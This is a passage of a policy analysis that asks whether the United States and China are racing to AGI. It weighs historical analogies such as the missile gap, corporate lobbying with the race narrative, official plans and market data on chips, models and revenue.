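Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a similar problem about institutions. If the only sign of a good training system is that the technology spread, the theory is circular. Ding concedes that he does not specify which arrangements work best. Drezner adds that the book leaves out politics, including the people who lose when a technology spreads. Ding himself suggests that wide adoption faces a political obstacle because its benefits are spread thinly, whereas support for a leading industry benefits a smaller group. This may partly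 explain why governments talk more about frontier models than about technical colleges.

A more basic limit is that Ding had only three industrial revolutions to study. He knew who had come out ahead in each, and the countries differed in much besides their engineers. He also compares software skills and computer use across a larger group of countries. This can show whether skills and adoption go together, but not whether adoption changes the ranking of great powers, because that ranking has changed too rarely for statistics to help much.

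### The bomb and the Moon

Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the same reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of Power*. They point out that most theories of military innovation are about narrow technologies such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They study electricity and conclude that a general-purpose technology affects military strength broadly and after a delay, partly by making the civilian economy more productive. They expect AI to follow this pattern.

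The Manhattan Project produced a narrow technology. Its goal was a working bomb, a test in the desert could show that it worked, and a few bombs were enough to change a war without anyone else in the economy learning to use them. Anyone who compares AGI with the bomb assumes that AGI will arrive at a recognisable moment, that a government can keep the work secret, and that the government's monopoly will last long enough to matter.

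The Manhattan Project only partly supports the last two assumptions. Soviet spies worked inside it, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons was short. AI companies that sell their models to the public would find secrecy even harder to maintain.

The race to the Moon had an even clearer finish line. In *Beyond the Space Race*, a 2025 commentary, the former US diplomat Max Scott argues that AI has no equivalent to reaching orbit or landing on the Moon. AI improves continuously, and researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. But the Moon was also a finish line chosen by one competitor. President Kennedy set that goal after the Soviet Union had already put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. David Sacks's 80 per cent target for the American AI stack is likewise a goal that one side set for itself.

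| Comparison | Finish line | Secrecy | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | The leader can hide its work | Lasts long enough to use |
| Space race | A public first, such as a Moon landing | Of little use, since the prize is prestige | Unnecessary; coming second still costs prestige |
| Missile gap | None; each side counts the other's weapons | Hides how strong or weak a rival is | None, but a temporary lead is dangerous |
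| Electricity, on Ding's account | None | Of little use, since the gains come from wide adoption | Unnecessary; a country can gain from foreign inventions |

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how National Intelligence Estimates, the joint forecasts of the American intelligence agencies, contributed to the alarm.

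| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength in 1961 | Soviet ICBM strength in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | No forecast given |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | No forecast given |
| August 1960 | From about 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (head of the CIA) or 700 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) |
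| October 1963 | 4, not counting the test range | 105–120, and about 15 more at the test range |

The last row is the closest to an actual count. It comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), which found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site.

The agencies knew a good deal about the missile because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was making. The estimate of August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, acknowledged that the agencies had not positively identified any operational launch site beyond the test range. They estimated the number of missiles from what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet generals would probably want.

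Army intelligence objected that the failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it made estimates too high. The Army turned out to be right, but its argument was weaker at the time than it looks now, because spy planes had photographed only a small part of the country and could have missed sites elsewhere.

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA historical study, also blame Soviet deception and American self-interest for the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him. The US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest estimates of its size. American spy satellites began to provide better evidence in August 1960, when the first fully successful one took more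 usable photographs than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights over the Soviet Union. By then the United States had begun or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental ballistic missile but chose not to build many. According to the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the Soviets probably decided in about 1958 to wait for a less cumbersome model. Meanwhile they deployed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American planners had assumed that the Soviets would have the same priorities they would have had in that position.

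Anyone who infers from a Chinese laboratory's test scores that Beijing is racing to AGI risks the same mistake, because what the laboratory can do doesn't show what the state has decided to build. But governments can also underestimate their rivals. The first Soviet atomic test came sooner than American intelligence had expected.

### Arms races and war

Scholars disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. Those who think they do often describe a spiral in which each side arms out of fear and the other sees its weapons as a sign of aggression. Those who believe in deterrence think failing to arm is more dangerous, because weakness invites attack. The best-known arms races had different outcomes. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from 1897 and went to war in 1914, while the United States and the Soviet Union also competed to arm but never fought each other directly.

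It is hard to separate cause from effect here. States that expect a war buy weapons, so arms races could often precede wars without causing them. A peaceful outcome is just as hard to interpret, since it may be due to deterrence or luck.

The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races were mistakes that wasted money, damaged relations and raised the risk of war. But he thinks a state that only wants security can be right to race when attack is easier than defence, when it is declining relative to a rival, or when new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete. Advocates of racing to AGI say the first and last conditions apply to AI, and some Americans would add the second. Glaser's argument therefore doesn't settle the case against racing, but advocates have to show that at least one of his conditions holds. If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as Fearon expects,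 they will struggle to show that attack has become easier or that existing weapons are obsolete.

This research is about weapons, but much of the competition over AI is for customers. Selling more chatbots does not threaten another country the way a new battleship does, unless governments treat the sales as part of a struggle for survival.

### When the technology does the research

If AI takes over AI research, a small lead may grow in a way that has no precedent in Ding's cases, since electric motors, for example, could not design better motors. Wei and Solingen raise the related possibility that AI is unique because it replaces workers and could therefore drive its own spread. In Ding's theory, a shortage of engineers holds adoption back. An AI that could do engineers' work would remove the shortage, and a country with poor technical schools might then adopt it almost as fast as a country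 with good ones. Ding does not address this possibility in his reply.

A defender of his theory could answer that engineering is only part of the work. In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, and many owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged the whole building. A hospital or bank that adopts AI has to give it access to records, decide who is responsible for the AI's errors, satisfy regulators and deal with resistance from some of its staff. Faster research produces more inventions for such institutions to absorb, but they still have to make these decisions themselves.

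A brief lead in AI might not bring economic dominance, even if AI spread through the economy much faster than earlier technologies. If a technology normally takes 30 years to spread and AI makes the process ten times as fast, adoption would still take three years. Späth estimates that open-weight models catch up within months, so rivals would have the same technology long before the leader's economy had finished adapting to it. A longer lead, or one that kept growing because AI did the research, would weaken this argument.

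A military breakthrough might not need wide adoption. A government that used AI to disarm a nuclear rival would need only a few specialists, as the United States did with the bomb. It would still have to build the sensors and weapons and trust them in a war. But Ding and Dafoe's study of electricity cannot rule out this possibility, because electricity never gave one country such a weapon.

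## What governments and companies say they are racing for

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The proposal in effect compared AI with the atomic bomb. China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, wrote in the People's Daily, a state newspaper, that AI was a transformative technology like the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer.

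The contrast is somewhat oversimplified, because the American commission can only make recommendations, while the Chinese one helps run the economy. Still, the claim that the two countries are racing to AGI needs evidence that both want to get there first, and their published plans and speeches are the obvious place to look for it.

### How the race story spread

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Liu draws on it for her article in Transformer.

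Alarm about Chinese AI began in 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warned in a sponsored article in The Atlantic of a contest at least as important as the space race. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there was still no sign of major Chinese investment in such a project.

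Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in fields such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that work under different rules. His notes for the hearing, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, also included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

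In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI gave official backing to the idea of an AI race with China, concluding that the United States was not ready to compete. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the technology industry. It recommended more federal money for research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission, was one of several officials whose work led to the chip controls of October 2022.

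Those controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT. The idea of a race to AGI became popular in Washington only after that release, so its popularity can't explain the controls, although Liu reports that concern about AGI was already one of the motives. By the end of the Biden administration, the president's senior officials were obsessed with the rivalry. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation its reporters had with them came back to China.

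### The race as an argument against rules

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Lawfare quotes the head of a technology trade association, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said that separate rules in every state would slow the country down. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law.

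A researcher at the think tank New America told Liu that anyone in Washington can get something done by attaching the word China to it. The ban's failure suggests this is an exaggeration. Liu and her colleagues show that lobbyists relied on the race argument, but it is harder to establish whether the argument changed any votes.

Companies used the argument again in March 2025, when the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage could drive developers abroad. But it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful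 AI system quickly, so not every company that invoked China was asking for less oversight.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the reasoning behind most of these requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to win and restores them once its lead is secure. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a short period of faster development brings a lasting lead, if the rules cause enough delay to matter, and if being first helps national security more than careless deployment harms it. Someone can believe that China is racing and still reject all three assumptions. If a safety test took two weeks, for example, a country with a lead of several months could require it and stay ahead.

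Republicans and Democrats have both used the race argument, often for different purposes. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that trailed China in AI would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Abiri finds that Democrats more often present well-designed rules as a way to keep the lead.

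### What the companies gain

AI companies profit from the idea of a race. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that this idea wins them support from the American government and potentially from many other governments. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which had defence contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

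These interests help explain why people repeat the claim so often, but they do not make it false. Aschenbrenner's fund fits sincere belief at least as well as cynicism, since its investments pay off if his forecast is right. The US Air Force also had an interest in a large missile gap, but it took satellite photography to refute its estimates.

Critics of the race story also have connections that give them an interest in the answer, and dismissing everyone with such an interest would leave few sources. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That foundation has close links to Anthropic and also funded think tanks that shaped President Biden's approach to China. Abiri teaches at Peking University.

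A person's claims deserve more scrutiny when their position changes with their interests. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Two years later, facing regulation at home, he warned senators about Chinese competition. He may have changed his mind about China for good reasons, but the Senate had cause to check his claim before acting on it.

### The official plans

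| Document | Stated goal | Place of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission's recommendation, 2024 | To race to AGI and acquire it | The goal itself |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Global dominance" in AI, through wide use of American technology | Not the measure of victory |
| China's New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | To be a world leader in AI by 2030 | Not the measure of success |
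| China's AI+ initiative | To bring AI into many industries, strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems | No mention of AGI or superintelligence |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Economic and social development, with AI as one part | A promise to "explore development paths" |

The White House opens the Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. To win it, the administration wants to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the construction of AI infrastructure, discourage states from regulating AI and buy more AI for the government, above all for the Pentagon. It also worries about censorship in Chinese models and Chinese companies' influence over international standards for facial recognition, as The Wire China points out. A government can have all these concerns without expecting AGI soon.

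Chinese planners put adoption first. AI+, like the 2015 Internet+ programme, focuses on spreading a technology through established industries. The government has also tried to supply more compute and data to both small and large firms. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Liu that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Its political goals include control of what people read, so a focus on practical uses may still do harm.

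The line about AGI in the Five-Year Plan is cautious, and Liu takes it to mean that the government has not committed itself to any particular method. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is hard to translate, but it is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide application more than a threshold that somebody will cross first. An American who reads "AGI" in a translation may therefore think of a race that the planners did not have in mind. But an official who wanted to beat the United States to AGI would use the same term, so the wording is weak evidence of what the government intends.

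Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. The prevailing view in Silicon Valley is that companies will get there by training language models with ever more compute. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, robots and factories are part of the route to AGI, so investing in them can be a way for China to pursue AGI rather than an alternative to it.

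### A race with different goals

Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach compared 81 official strategies, white papers and policy reports that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. They analysed each government's texts as a story with a setting, a cast and a plot. They summarised the work for the British International Studies Association in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*.

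In the American account, the United States is a leader under challenge that must win the race, or at least avoid losing it, to keep its military superiority and its position in the world. In the Chinese account, AI is a historic opportunity for national "rejuvenation", and China will catch up with the United States and then overtake it. The EU is content to be one leader among several and hopes to become known for trustworthy AI. Chinese documents emphasize economic and social change more than American ones do, and military uses less, though the comparison covers only what China chose to publish. It also ends before the Action Plan and AI+, so it does not cover how official attitudes to AGI have developed since.

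The study complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese officials, too, describe a competition that they intend to win, and they set their 2030 goal five years before ChatGPT appeared. The two findings are compatible because China can lead the world's AI industry, and enjoy the status that Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues think all three powers want, without being first to AGI.

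The Chinese statements that Abiri quotes are about rivalry and self-reliance. Xi Jinping called in 2018 for China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he described AI as a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen has called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. These statements don't quite support Abiri's claim that Party leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. None of them mentions AGI or suggests that the country that comes second will not survive, and the official report of Xi's 2025 speech stressed practical applications.

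Abiri also points to China's rules for generative AI. A 2023 draft would have required companies to obtain a licence before offering any such service. Regulators dropped this general requirement from the final version but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. This shows that Beijing was willing to relax a rule to help its AI companies, but it is weak evidence of a race to AGI, because a government that simply wanted the industry to grow would do the same.

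### Denying chips or selling them

Americans who agree that the United States must win the race disagree about what to do with its best chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep them from China. He expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. By this reasoning, a few years without enough chips could keep China behind permanently.

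In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described what democracies might do with such a lead. A group of allied countries would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' supply of chips. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior military. Amodei hoped this could produce an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2026, he called for frontier development to slow down.

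Anthropic had also used the theory to raise money. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Open-weight models catch up quickly enough to make this prediction look doubtful, although the later generations it concerns have only begun to appear.

David Sacks defines victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips widely. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts that in May 2025 he cited the need to win the race to justify exporting advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He also argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that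 AGI is imminent as a harmful distraction that events had in effect disproved.

Much of the dispute depends on when AGI will arrive. If it is two years away, a chip shortage now might decide the outcome, and customers' loyalty in ten years hardly matters. If it is decades away, China has time to respond to an embargo by building its own chip industry. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden's restrictions are at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Amodei could reply that this innovation matters little if the new chips arrive too late.

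Some people favour export controls for reasons other than AGI. In Senate committee testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith praised the Trump administration for recognising that America must win the race, then defended the controls. He based his case on economic growth, innovation and military affairs. Someone who expects no sudden leap in AI can still object to selling a rival the means to improve its weapons.

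The companies' positions match their business interests. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, called the export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so it has little to lose from an embargo. Both companies talk about winning but recommend opposite policies, so a listener can learn almost nothing from the word about what either wants the government to do. In August 2026, Zuckerberg combined the two approaches when he called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

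### The case that China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that it was imminent. Those advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work, so these sources agree but are not fully independent.

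The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI, which supports the claim that China is racing. In April 2026, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, compared with about $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft by itself had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan said the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest were only about compute and AGI.

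Chinese companies are spending much less than American ones by these figures, but that does not necessarily mean they want AGI less. Chan says that export controls and a lack of capital hold Chinese laboratories back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says that China has good reason to emphasise adoption because it has fewer advanced chips but strong industries, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers. If scarcity explains the strategy, a better supply of chips could change it, and the Chinese state might then support a race for which it has so far thought it lacked the resources.

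Official language has also moved in that direction. AI+ did not mention AGI, but the Five-Year Plan has a phrase about it. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence. These signs are modest, but one would expect to see them early in a change of policy.

China might also have a secret AGI programme. The Manhattan Project did not appear in the American government's public plans, and a Chinese equivalent would not appear in AI+, which is a public plan for officials and companies. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing debates policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public statements and rule changes. The absence of AGI from a published plan is therefore very poor evidence about what a closed laboratory is doing, though it is good evidence about what the Party is asking the whole country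 to do.

Other evidence makes a large secret programme less likely. If Silicon Valley is right about how to build AGI, the state would have to gather a great deal of computing power in one place, and Liu reports no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies release some of their best models with open weights, and Beijing encourages this. A state that expected those models to give it a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to stop the releases. It could still keep a better model secret, so the releases are weaker evidence against a secret programme than against the idea that the companies' public work is part of a national race to AGI.

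It is just as hard to judge whether governments mean what they say. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that states should not use AI to seek military hegemony, and accused an unnamed developed country of seeking hegemony in technology. Any government that was behind would find this useful to say, whether or not it planned to act differently once ahead. A five-year plan deserves more weight than a speech to foreigners because Chinese officials have to act on the plan.

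The same difficulty affects the latest signals from Beijing. Xi and Trump discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to use dialogue between their governments and to prevent the misuse of AI. Days later the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review ran Edemilson Paraná's opinion piece *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), which accepts that the rivalry is real but rejects describing it as a race. A government that did not want to race would welcome such an article, but so would one that was losing and hoped to slow the leader down.

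Paraná describes how two governments could end up in a race neither planned. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. The military historian Lawrence Freedman, in an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), adds that domestic pressure can keep states competing as much as real geopolitical need can. Trump's remark in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" helped him politically at home, but Chinese officials could also read it.

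There is a little direct evidence of this effect. The White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, at about the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One person's complaint does not establish how the Party reacted. But Rendall and colleagues also wrote in October 2026 that China might feel compelled to start racing if the story of a race takes hold. They do not think it is racing yet.

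Published plans do not prevent governments from changing course. Washington went from trying to contain China's AI to promoting exports of American AI within months of a change of president, and Beijing could also change course if its leaders became convinced that AGI was close. Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of racing, expected them to do so. He wrote in 2024 that the picture could look very different once the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, so even he thought the Chinese effort had yet to begin.

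## Market data on chips, models and users

A government can change its plans within months, but acquiring chips, data centres and customers takes longer, so records of what companies have bought, built and sold are a useful check on official statements. China ranks a distant second or a narrow first, depending on whether one counts money, machines or downloads. Many of the figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that derives them from company accounts, customs records and analysts' reports.

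### Chips and computing power

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them would be misleading. Epoch AI instead measures them in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak calculations per second with those of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100s by the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, including chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

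The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is about an eighth of the world's stock in January.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the Chinese company Huawei's chip output for 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. That could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei has nevertheless become the largest source of AI computing power in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* links this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports to China after Washington tightened its controls.

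Peak speed is an imperfect measure because memory and the connections between chips limit how fast chips work in practice. When Epoch accounted for these limits, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak computing power had grown 2.6 times. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use, because a chip maker records a sale when it delivers to the firm that assembles the servers, and the chips may not start work in a data centre until weeks or months later.

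According to Epoch's import data, which combine customs records with domestic production, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, based on Epoch's ownership data and measured by the electricity the chips draw. Späth's figure for China was 15 per cent.

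Smuggling could account for some of that difference. Epoch's ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 13 per cent of the 15 million worldwide. At the top of the range, China's share would still be just under 20 per cent.

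Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow this, and neither its smuggling estimate nor its ownership data include the rented capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as a minimum because little information about the clusters is public. Correcting for these gaps would narrow the American lead but seems unlikely to close it. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

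### How far Chinese models trail

The United States produced 104 notable new language models in 2024 and 2025, China 62 and South Korea 9, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), in which the bank MUFG summarises Epoch's data. The count gives modest and frontier models the same weight, and it depends on what Epoch considers notable. American developers made about 70 per cent of the language models that needed the most compute.

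It would be more useful to know how many months Chinese developers need to match the best American models, but most available estimates compare open models with closed ones. People easily confuse the two gaps because Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that in hacking and other cyber skills, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, so the best Chinese model is at most six or seven months behind in these skills. The gap is smaller if any Chinese company has a stronger closed model. The result may not hold for other skills.

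The two gaps can also change independently. If an American laboratory released the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would close, but Chinese developers would be as far behind as before. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, open models would fall further behind even though China had lost no ground. Späth's estimate of three to six months is also for open models, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

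In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If distillation explains much of their progress, Chinese developers could stay close behind the leaders but would find it hard to overtake them. They would lose ground if American companies managed to stop distillation.

### Downloads of open models

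Developers get most open-weight models from the website Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work for Hugging Face, which has more exact records than it publishes. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For their rankings, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

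Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent, the first time China had been ahead. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone had 14 per cent of the total. Over the whole period since 2020, the United States had 27.5 per cent of downloads and China 6.3 per cent.

More than half of the recent downloads belong to neither country in this count, because the models came from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups. Many of them repackage models made by others. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of the downloads, almost as many as China. Crediting each repackaged model to its original developer might widen or reverse China's lead of 1.3 percentage points.

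Download counts also don't measure how much people use a model. A company can serve a million customers from a single download, and a hobbyist may download ten models without running any. Most downloads are of small models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, compared with a trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

More recent figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from many companies. Chinese models' share of the text processed there rose from about 20 per cent to 48 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*. But Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because its range of users and models is limited and it over-represents models that developers can't reach by other routes. Its figures also measure text rather than spending. If Chinese models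 cost a fifth as much as the rest, 48 per cent of the text would account for only about 16 per cent of spending.

### Revenue and investment

The American lead is largest in revenue. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $105 billion a year and six leading Chinese developers $11 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). The figures are annualised, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic accounts for about $65 billion of the American total and OpenAI for $40 billion. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, leads the Chinese companies with $4 billion. Estimates by Rhodium Group, a research firm, in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) come to nearly the same total, although Rhodium puts DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million and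 Epoch puts it at $1 billion.

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September 2026 in filings for its planned stock-market listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Four times that is about $68 billion, close to the estimate above.

Comparing revenue between companies is harder. When customers buy models through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The totals also leave out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI. For ByteDance and Alibaba, they mainly cover sales of model access, not what AI adds to their other businesses.

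Chinese developers earn little partly because they charge low prices, and partly because anyone can sell access to an open-weight model. The journalist 张 gives an example in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and offered it on OpenRouter at half price. A day later, 12 competitors were selling access to it. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. Use of the model on OpenRouter grew by 17 per cent over this period, but Zhipu's share of that use fell from 88 to 22 per cent.

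Epoch estimates that only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. A ranking by developers' revenue therefore understates how much people use Chinese models. Some of the money that doesn't reach the developers goes to American companies. Moonshot is reportedly asking for up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from services based on its Kimi K3 model.

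The gap between China and the US is a little smaller in investment than in revenue. A Chinese news report on Rhodium's work, 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), puts Chinese companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at 932 billion yuan, or about $139 billion, more than double the year before. It puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

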